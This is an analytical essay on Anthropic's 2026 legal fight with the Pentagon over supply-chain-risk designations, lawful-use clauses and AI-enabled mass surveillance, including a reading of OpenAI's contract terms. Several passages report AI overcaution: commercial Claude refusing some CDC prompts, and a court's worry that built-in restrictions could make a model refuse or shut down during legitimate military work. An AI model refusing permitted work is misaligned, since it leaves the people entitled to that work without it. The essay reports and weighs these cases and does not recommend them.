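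In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose, according to press reports. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Of the four companies that received $200 million awards in July 2025, only Anthropic still refused such terms two months after the designation.

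Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers' choice and, in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

The government has since tightened its position toward all suppliers. A presidential memo issued in June requires them to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or change an AI model that troops rely on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

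### Two designations, two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, in two letters that reached the company on 4 March. The letters invoked different laws, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, whether as a direct contractor or a subcontractor, but they define the danger differently and send legal challenges to different courts.

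| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
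| Notice to the supplier | Congress required notice to its own committees instead | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both suits on 9 March. It could not combine them, because the 2018 law allows only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, to review an exclusion under § 4713. The San Francisco suit also challenged Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors.

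On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked all the government actions challenged in her court, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

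### The San Francisco ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The most important was retaliation under the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was "a substantial motivating factor" in those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

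Lin cited the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had denounced Anthropic's "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In the memo, Michael wrote that the risk rose when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing supported the same conclusion, since the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal and before the Pentagon had done the paperwork for a designation.

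The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised its product. The government had also argued in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. If so, Lin reasoned, signing would not have spared the company the designation, so its refusal to sign could not be the whole explanation.

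This reasoning is weakest where it relies on the two years in which the Pentagon accepted the restrictions without dispute. The Pentagon did so under an older policy, which Hegseth changed in January. A new demand could explain its new reaction without any grudge about speech. But that would explain the end of a contract more easily than a ban at agencies with no military role, or an order to contractors that the government admitted had no basis in any statute.

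Lin also rejected the technical case for treating Anthropic as dangerous. Michael had written that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. Anthropic said in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or switch off Claude once it is running on a Pentagon system. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon tests each version before approving it. Anthropic also can't see what Pentagon users type, so it had no technical way to enforce its ban on mass surveillance or find out directly whether users broke it.

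In its arguments to Lin, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and said that the difference was trust. Lin held that this was not enough under § 3252, because the statute is about adversaries who covertly tamper with systems, not suppliers who openly insist on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped the required step of explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered.

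Lin found that due process required the government to give Anthropic its reasons and hear the company's answer before acting, since nothing in the record showed an emergency. An emergency became less plausible by April, when officials were discussing uses for Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA had begun deploying it.

The trade publication MeriTalk noted that Lin's ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

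### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) (Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". He also cited the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform when needed, and that this doubt amounted to a risk the 2018 law covers. He described the danger that an overly constrained model would shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

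The judges had signaled this approach at the hearing in May, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The argument's weakness is that it applies to every large language model, including those of the companies that signed. Anthropic differed from those companies by refusing to sign, so the majority's case depends heavily on treating that refusal as evidence about how Claude would behave.

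On retaliation, Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage that appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he relied on the chronology. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it a contract and seeking more business. The Pentagon did not retaliate after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the company turned down a contract term that the department considered essential. Katsas read Hegseth's post as an insulting complaint about that refusal, and wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

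Anthropic's due-process claim also failed. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon act first and give notice afterward when there is an urgent security need. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

Henderson thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question. As Constantin summarizes her reading, the law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She wrote that the law's history concerns hostile states and that a contractor openly enforcing its own terms is a different case. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

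Critics of the majority have mostly agreed with her about the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority used a dictionary to define key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

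### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different government actions under different laws, so their readings of the statutes do not contradict each other. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might covertly subvert a system. The D.C. Circuit applied a definition that covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, and the majority read it to include Anthropic's openly declared restrictions.

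The difference also affects which facts matter. Lin describes one case in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. This is weak evidence of sabotage, and Lin gave it little weight. It better supports Katsas's point that built-in limits can interfere with legitimate work, although the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, not the version that had refused.

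The courts do disagree on the Constitution. Looking at the same posts and the same week in February, Lin saw the government punishing Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas saw the end of a negotiation. They may disagree partly because they were reviewing different actions. Excluding a supplier from Pentagon systems looks like a purchasing decision, while telling every federal agency and military contractor to shun a company looks much more like a penalty. But Lin also found that the § 3252 designation itself was retaliatory, and it's hard to see how Hegseth could have had an unlawful motive for one letter and a lawful motive for the other, dated the same day.

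Neither court can overrule the other. The government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Trump's ban at other agencies and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings remain blocked.

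### What the courts left open

Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither settled whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze Americans' data in bulk. Lin described the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI as a matter of public concern, which helped make Anthropic's statements protected speech, but she didn't say what those limits should be. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could treat a lawful-use clause as essential, but did not need to decide which kinds of surveillance are lawful. A company that signs such a clause today is agreeing to whatever surveillance the law turns out to allow.

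On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had let the Pentagon act without any prior process and had disregarded straightforward evidence of retaliation. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the request. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a narrow way to rule for Anthropic, because they could decide the case on the statute without addressing the First Amendment.

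The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month.

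## The case for allowing every lawful use

The Pentagon holds that only the Constitution and the law should limit how the military uses a tool it has bought. Some people who objected to its treatment of Anthropic still accept this position. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls it "an entirely defensible principle" and compares Anthropic with Raytheon, which makes missiles but has no say over the Pentagon's targets.

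Officials insisted that allowing every lawful use would not threaten Americans' privacy. According to AP, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February 2026 that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans with AI and that such surveillance was illegal. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and to let Anthropic join its AI ethics board. Anthropic answered that the new wording came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

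Michael said the military would not sign away its freedom to defend the country in a contract with a company. On that view, the Pentagon should not promise to avoid using Claude for mass surveillance, even if it had no interest in doing so. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Supporters of a lawful-use clause offer four main reasons to trust officials instead of suppliers.

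### Elected officials and unelected suppliers

The accountability argument is that, in a democracy, whoever decides which uses of AI are acceptable should be someone voters can remove and courts can overrule. Generals and intelligence chiefs answer to an elected president, and Congress writes the laws that govern them and controls their budgets, while a technology executive answers to investors and customers. So when a supplier wants to forbid a use the law allows, the law should prevail.

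Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, asks in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* what the standard could be "if not laws, which are passed by an elected Congress". He quotes Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells weapons to the Pentagon, warning against handing "the real levers of power to billionaires and corpos". Amy Zegart, a foreign-policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, objected to "one company, elected by nobody" dictating the conditions under which the government protects Americans.

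Thompson's main argument is that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it independently. This is a prediction about how states behave, and it doesn't justify any particular use of AI.

The economist David Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, replied to Zegart that Anthropic was only stating what it would not sell, and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. He compared the company to someone who decides not to join the army, since nobody elects that person either. Henderson thinks a country is better off when its government has to find willing participants.

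Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but objects that Anthropic wanted to be embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He works for the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

How much this adds to Zegart's argument depends on how easily the Pentagon can replace a supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the only large AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so by refusing, Anthropic came close to deciding what the military could do. By September the Pentagon had moved most of that work to other companies. Henderson's comparison therefore fits September better than February, and it would fail if one company ever held a lasting lead.

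### Who decides what is lawful

The accountability argument also assumes that voters and courts can find out how the government interprets the law. In surveillance they often can't, because officials may keep their interpretation secret.

The bulk phone-records program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 is the standard example. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers told the FISA court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant because any of them might later matter. The court accepted this argument. Someone could have read the statute closely and still not have known that the NSA was collecting records of their calls.

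The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-member agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, concluded in a January 2014 report that Section 215 didn't authorize the NSA's phone records collection program. Three members agreed with the report's conclusions and two disagreed, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. According to a passage reproduced by Techdirt (2014), secrecy makes accountability harder because people have to know what the law is before they can hold their representatives responsible for it.

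Defenders of the program could answer that it had more oversight than its critics implied. Judges renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the Board's overview (reproduced by barnoldlaw, 2014). Members of the intelligence committees knew about the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. But Congress acted only after Snowden broke the law by leaking documents. Thompson also remarks that one might have hoped the phone companies had taken a stand like Anthropic's. That hope is hard to reconcile with leaving such decisions entirely to elected officials.

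A better reply is that suppliers can't solve the secrecy problem. Since Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, it might never learn that an agency had a secret interpretation of the company's ban on mass surveillance.

The law on bulk data is also permissive where officials interpret it openly. A participant in a Hoover Institution discussion said that "all legal use" could include what people would ordinarily call mass surveillance. Axios similarly noted that a lawful-use clause gives the Pentagon discretion, since Congress has yet to set clear guardrails for AI. Defense One (2026) reported that the January 2026 strategy requiring such clauses also ordered the removal of "blockers" to data sharing within the department. An analyst might therefore be able to combine more records without any change in the law.

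Some supporters of the Pentagon's principle accept that the law needs work. Thompson admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, because many supposed safeguards were just the effort that surveillance used to take. He wants new laws and stronger oversight. Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, likewise says that the Pentagon should maximize its abilities "subject to the law", and that the public should demand tighter law if it dislikes the result. The strength of this argument for a lawful-use clause depends on how likely Congress is to pass such laws. The argument would be considerably stronger if the Pentagon published how it interprets the law on using purchased data about Americans, since voters and courts could then respond.

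### Tools that have to work in an emergency

In Michael's favorite examples, there is very little time to react. In one, a hypersonic missile is ninety seconds away and only an automated system can respond fast enough. In another, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers.

In both cases a commander needs to know beforehand that the software will work. If the supplier reserves the right to forbid some uses, the commander can't be sure, and asking for permission may take longer than the emergency lasts. A military that relies on such a tool accepts a risk it could avoid by buying from someone else. "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle," Michael said in a podcast quoted by SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

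The worry has a precedent. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Wildeford writes that analysts went without tools they had been promised and that programs had to start over. Many people at the Pentagon concluded that Silicon Valley would abandon them when their work became politically awkward.

The Pentagon and Anthropic dispute what Anthropic said about emergencies. A defense official told the Washington Post that Michael had asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, and that Amodei's answer was roughly to call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defense, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*,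 which republished the story. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that twenty people in the room could confirm his version. He also said Anthropic had granted exceptions for some of his scenarios, which suggests the company was less rigid than the Pentagon's public statements implied.

The main objection is that Anthropic can't switch off or change a model already running on Pentagon systems, as it showed in court. It can refuse to renew a contract, as Google did, or to supply the next version, but that threatens a project over months and doesn't affect a battle in progress.

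The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm and to respect values "such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might refuse a surveillance task without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should. A lawful-use clause alone wouldn't prevent this, because the clause binds the company and the refusal comes from training. The Pentagon would also have to test any company's model for such refusals and ask for one that doesn't make them.

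The argument fits surveillance of Americans less well than it fits missile defense, because building profiles from purchased data rarely has to happen within seconds. The best counterexample is a search for an unknown attacker in the hours after a bombing, when investigators might want to run software over every phone record and camera image they can get. Suppliers could write an exception for such searches. Records of how often restrictions have delayed urgent work would help settle how much the Pentagon loses by accepting them. Few examples are public, and the best-documented refusals did not involve the Pentagon's version of Claude.

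### Rules that have to cover unforeseen cases

Michael also objects to relying on exceptions. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of things he couldn't do, including planning a strike. He spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic and getting exceptions one at a time. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said.

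This workability argument has three premises: the Pentagon cannot predict how it will use a general-purpose tool over the next twenty years; phrases like "mass surveillance" are too vague to settle new cases by themselves; and a department that has to consult its supplier on every doubtful case will be too slow to function. The law is the natural alternative because the government already employs people to interpret it and has courts to resolve disagreements. A senior official made the same case in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying there was considerable gray area around both of Anthropic's restrictions.

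The premise that the boundaries are unclear is well supported. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". Suppose a Navy analyst uses Claude to search purchased phone locations for foreign agents near a submarine base. The purpose is ordinary counterintelligence, but the search also covers thousands of Americans who live or work nearby. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a ban on mass surveillance forbids this search.

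Michael found Anthropic's position on such data hypocritical, since AI companies gather enormous amounts of it themselves. "You guys buy databases, you guys scrape the internet at mass scale," he recalled thinking. The comparison is fair when it comes to collection, but the government, unlike a company training a chatbot, can arrest people and revoke security clearances.

He also said domestic surveillance wasn't the department's business: "we're not the FBI, we're not the Department of Homeland Security". The Pentagon's main missions do lie elsewhere, but Just Security points out that in 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard members and active-duty Marines to six American cities to police protests.

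Peter Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, gave Scientific American two possible explanations for the complaint about gray areas. Either AI has made surveillance impossible to define, or officials want to do what Anthropic forbids and "don't want to say that, so they call it a gray area". An outsider can't tell which is right from the negotiations alone.

A more basic problem is that "lawful" has gray areas too. The legality of the phone-records program depended on the meaning of "relevant", which is at least as vague as "mass". Under a lawful-use clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers decide such questions instead of the two parties negotiating them, and when the surveillance is secret, a court may never hear them. Supporters can fairly reply that government lawyers are at least bound by statutes and overseen by inspectors general, while a company's usage policy is not.

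The number of restrictions in dispute also matters. Michael's 25 pages are a good argument against a long list of prohibitions, but Anthropic had agreed to give up most of them. Amodei said that, as far as the company knew, the remaining two had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The Pentagon's case would be much stronger if it released a list of lawful projects it had dropped or delayed because of those two, instead of relying on hypothetical examples involving missiles.

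### Finding threats and solving crimes

The security argument is that unrestricted AI can go through all the information agencies have no time to read, some of which would reveal a plot or identify a murderer. By this argument, restricting bulk analysis protects some people's privacy but leaves some attackers and criminals unidentified, and they go on to harm others. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA in 2013, defended bulk collection by saying that one needs the haystack to find the needle.

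Some supporters add that machines are better for privacy than human analysts. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in the Washington Post in 2005 that sifting by computer "keeps most private data from being read by any intelligence officer". He reasoned that a computer isn't sentient, so it can't invade anyone's privacy by scanning an email that it then discards.

Posner's point is strongest where people would otherwise do the same search by hand. If analysts would never have searched the material, the software adds scrutiny instead of replacing it. A machine's conclusion can also harm people even if nobody reads the rest of their file, for example when a false alarm sends officers to their door. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), written for EFF, Guariglia objects that secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when generative AI makes mistakes. An agency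 could test Posner's claim by counting how many people's records its staff opened before and after introducing the software.

The evidence on whether surveillance programs work is mixed, and most of it is older than today's AI. In 2013 Alexander said that NSA programs had helped to understand or disrupt 54 terrorism-related activities. When senators pressed the agency's deputy director, John Inglis, about the phone records, he could name only one case that came close to depending on them.

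The Oversight Board used classified documents and briefings to examine whether that program's records had made a concrete difference to any investigation, or whether investigators had learned the same things by other means. The Board could not find "a single instance" of the records making such a difference in a case that threatened the United States (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records*, 2014). It found one case in seven years in which the program had arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect. That suspect wasn't planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

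Congress replaced the program in 2015 with one in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to particular suspects. The replacement did little better. By 2019 it had cost about $100 million and contributed to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it didn't already have (Setzer 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). After one of those two reports, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, while the other led to a significant investigation.

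Inglis had defended the original program as an insurance policy, an argument with some merit. A search that finds no American contacts can tell investigators where not to look, a benefit that a count of foiled plots leaves out. But almost any program would count as useful by that standard, including one that never found anything.

In July 2014, the Board was much more favorable about Section 702, the law that lets the NSA collect the communications of chosen foreigners abroad through American companies. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information collected under this law. In the cases the Board reviewed, that information first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot about thirty times and helped an existing investigation about twenty times. Most of those plots were abroad. The Board still made ten recommendations for protecting privacy, starting with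 clearer criteria for choosing targets, according to GTS Coalition's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Data Collection*.

These case reviews can't show what would have happened without the program, but the contrast is still informative because the same Board, with access to classified information, reached opposite conclusions. Most of the Section 702 successes began with surveillance of a specific person the government had reason to suspect, so they are far better evidence for targeted collection than for searching everybody's records. In 2023 the Board again found Section 702 valuable, but it said the government had given little justification for the FBI's millions of searches of the collected data for information about Americans.

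A supporter of AI analysis could reply that the phone-records program failed because its tools were crude. Analysts started with suspicious phone numbers, fewer than 300 in 2012, and followed the chain of calls outward. A modern system could combine calls with travel, purchases and messages, and might find patterns nobody had thought to look for. That is possible, but the Board's main complaint was that the program gave the FBI information it already had, so better analysis would help only if the records contained something new.

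Police argue that number-plate readers improve security, and researchers have tested the readers in randomized trials. Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011) randomly chose fifteen of thirty crime hot spots in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions and sent patrols with plate readers to them. They found no detectable drop in overall crime or car theft. In Mesa, Arizona, Bruce Taylor and colleagues (2012) compared officers using readers with officers checking plates by hand. The officers with readers checked many more plates and recovered more stolen cars.

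Neither trial measured what Flock's customers mostly praise, the ability to search weeks of stored sightings after a crime. The company's in-house estimate doesn't establish how much that helps. A police department that buys cameras may also hire detectives or change how it records solved cases, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. Cities could get a better answer by installing cameras in randomly chosen districts first and comparing how many crimes detectives solved there with how many they solved in districts still without cameras.

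Intelligence agencies could run a similar test in secret and publish the totals. Two groups of analysts would work the same old cases, one with the AI system and one without it, and the agencies would count the real threats each group found, the innocent people each flagged and the hours each spent. If the AI group found plots that the other missed, a restriction on bulk analysis would measurably reduce security. If the system mainly produced names the FBI already had, the security argument for it would be as weak as the one for the phone-records program was in 2014.

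## The case for limits set by AI companies

Much of the surveillance that Anthropic refuses to support is legal, and the company doesn't claim otherwise. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. Each record may be innocuous, but powerful AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for a great many people. According to EFF, an agency could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque because they visited its website, followed its social media accounts and were nearby during services.

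Amodei argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. On this view, a company shouldn't help with a use just because it is legal. The company may refuse, and the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

The claim about the law is partly right. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says these techniques would have been unimaginable when Congress enacted the current rules. But Congress knows that agencies buy data. Amodei himself mentions bipartisan opposition to the practice in Congress, so legislators have had the chance to forbid it but haven't. They may have decided to allow it, or they may simply be gridlocked. Congress has decided much less about what software may do with the records afterward, and Axios found few laws limiting what the government can do with AI.

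Anthropic also argues in its complaint that AI surveillance is more likely than older methods to make mistakes and to amplify their effects, and says it has never tested Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A supplier usually knows its product's weaknesses better than its customers do. But Anthropic lets agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, where a false match can also do serious harm, so unreliability can't fully explain why it forbids similar work on Americans. The restriction rests mainly on Amodei's belief that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values".

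### What Anthropic forbids

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the rules for ordinary customers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, detected the latest change to it in October 2026, according to its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Customers may not use Claude to "target or track" people through their location, biometric data, online activity, messages or contacts without their consent. The ban covers both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data", so customers can't avoid it by obtaining the records another way first. The policy also forbids using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to identify anonymous people in order to surveil them.

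The policy exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account. It also allows analysis of aggregated or anonymized data, content moderation, and legal research by police, as long as the customer doesn't use them for a forbidden purpose.

These rules protect people of any nationality, but Anthropic can relax them for governments. It may "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* objects that this clause gives the public no way to learn which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

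The early exceptions were narrow. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from the Claude 3 period, Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns and give early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By early 2026, the Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations.

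Claude Gov also refuses less often than the commercial version when asked to handle classified documents or analyze threats.

The surveillance restriction that remained after these changes is a contractual ban on "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the D.C. Circuit opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The public knows the ban mainly by that phrase, and Anthropic has not published a definition of "mass" for its government contracts. The ban is much narrower than the rule for ordinary customers, who may not track even one person of any nationality without consent.

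### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI accepted a lawful-use clause and tried to write limits into the same contract. Its usage policy already gave more weight to what the law allows. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, the policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may leave room for monitoring that the law authorizes.

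OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the surveillance language published on 28 February and the additions made on 2 March, but not the whole contract.

| | 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Forbidden surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Intentional "domestic surveillance", including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
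| People protected | U.S. persons | U.S. persons and nationals |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | Buying or using it for such surveillance is forbidden |
| Intelligence work | Must follow existing law and directives | The Pentagon affirms that agencies like the NSA won't use the service |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts military policing, and other laws permit | No change |

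The February version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon added little to existing law. OpenAI named mass domestic surveillance as one of its red lines, but the contract language it published doesn't use that phrase. The Pentagon agreed to avoid "unconstrained monitoring" of private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, FISA and several other laws and directives. Under that wording, monitoring that follows a directive is constrained no matter how many people it covers. The term "private information" was also weak, because the intelligence agencies' rules treat data that anyone can buy as publicly available.

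The March additions are considerably stronger. Under them, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Because this wording omits "mass", it can protect a single American, which Anthropic's phrase doesn't clearly do, though how much it protects them depends on a few words.

The word *intentionally* exempts accidents, which is sensible because an analyst can't always tell whose message is in a file. But it may also exempt results that everyone could foresee. A Navy analyst who searches phone locations near a submarine base for foreign agents knows that most of the phones belong to Americans, but can say that none of those Americans was the target. The NSA already reasons this way when it calls the collection of Americans' messages incidental.

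The sentence opens with *Consistent with applicable laws*, which could plausibly mean either that the ban applies in addition to the law or that it goes only as far as the law does. On the second reading, the ban would still allow any lawful surveillance of Americans, and the sentence would add almost nothing.

The rest of the amendment favors the first reading. In it, the Pentagon says it understands the limit to prohibit deliberate monitoring through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Buying such information is currently lawful, so the sentence would be pointless if the ban covered only illegal acts. But taken literally, the first reading would stop the Pentagon from using the model on an American suspected of spying, even if a judge had approved a wiretap. It's hard to believe the Pentagon meant to agree to that. An exception for named suspects under a court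 order would have avoided the problem.

OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law could not loosen the limits, but the published wording doesn't clearly establish this. The only rule it ties to a dated version is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws since. "Applicable laws" would normally include any law in force at the time.

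In the phrase *U.S. persons and nationals*, the word "nationals" adds a small group who are not citizens, mostly people born in American Samoa. The phrase still leaves out tourists, foreign students and people without legal status. An American living in Paris is a U.S. person, but it's unclear whether watching them there counts as "domestic" surveillance.

The sentence on purchased data is the most valuable addition. It covers both "procurement" and "use", so a Pentagon office could not avoid it by borrowing records another agency had bought. It doesn't mention records an agency gets for free, such as tax files or copies of public web pages, so the general ban would have to cover those. A broker's location data might carry only a device number, but the word "identifiable" should cover it if the agency can work out the owner.

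According to Amodei's leaked memo, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic a few days earlier to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". If that is right, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI similar to one it had resisted from Anthropic. It may have softened its position because of public criticism. It may also have thought that the words *intentionally* and *deliberate* would still allow the work it wanted to do.

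The exclusion of the NSA keeps OpenAI's service from the agency that holds the most intercepted communications. OpenAI says serving the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would require a new agreement, so the exclusion should also cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, which receives purchased phone-location data. It might not cover US Special Operations Command, a military command that reportedly bought data from a Muslim prayer app. Because the exclusion applies to who uses the service, another Pentagon office might still be able to run NSA reports through it. It is also unclear how binding the exclusion is, because OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it but the contract wording OpenAI quotes does not include it.

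### Three test cases

A military command preparing to send troops to a city might buy location data from phones at a recent demonstration and ask a model to summarize where the phones' owners live and which other protests they attended.

Anthropic's rules for ordinary customers plainly forbid this summary. Its Pentagon restriction probably does too if there were thousands of protesters, although the Pentagon doesn't regard the use of purchased data as mass surveillance. Tracking forty protesters might not count as "mass" surveillance under any definition. OpenAI's February terms would probably have allowed the summary if the command could point to a lawful purpose. Its March terms forbid it because the command is deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. The command might still ask only how many phones were present and which roads the crowd used, which is planning information that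 doesn't single anyone out.

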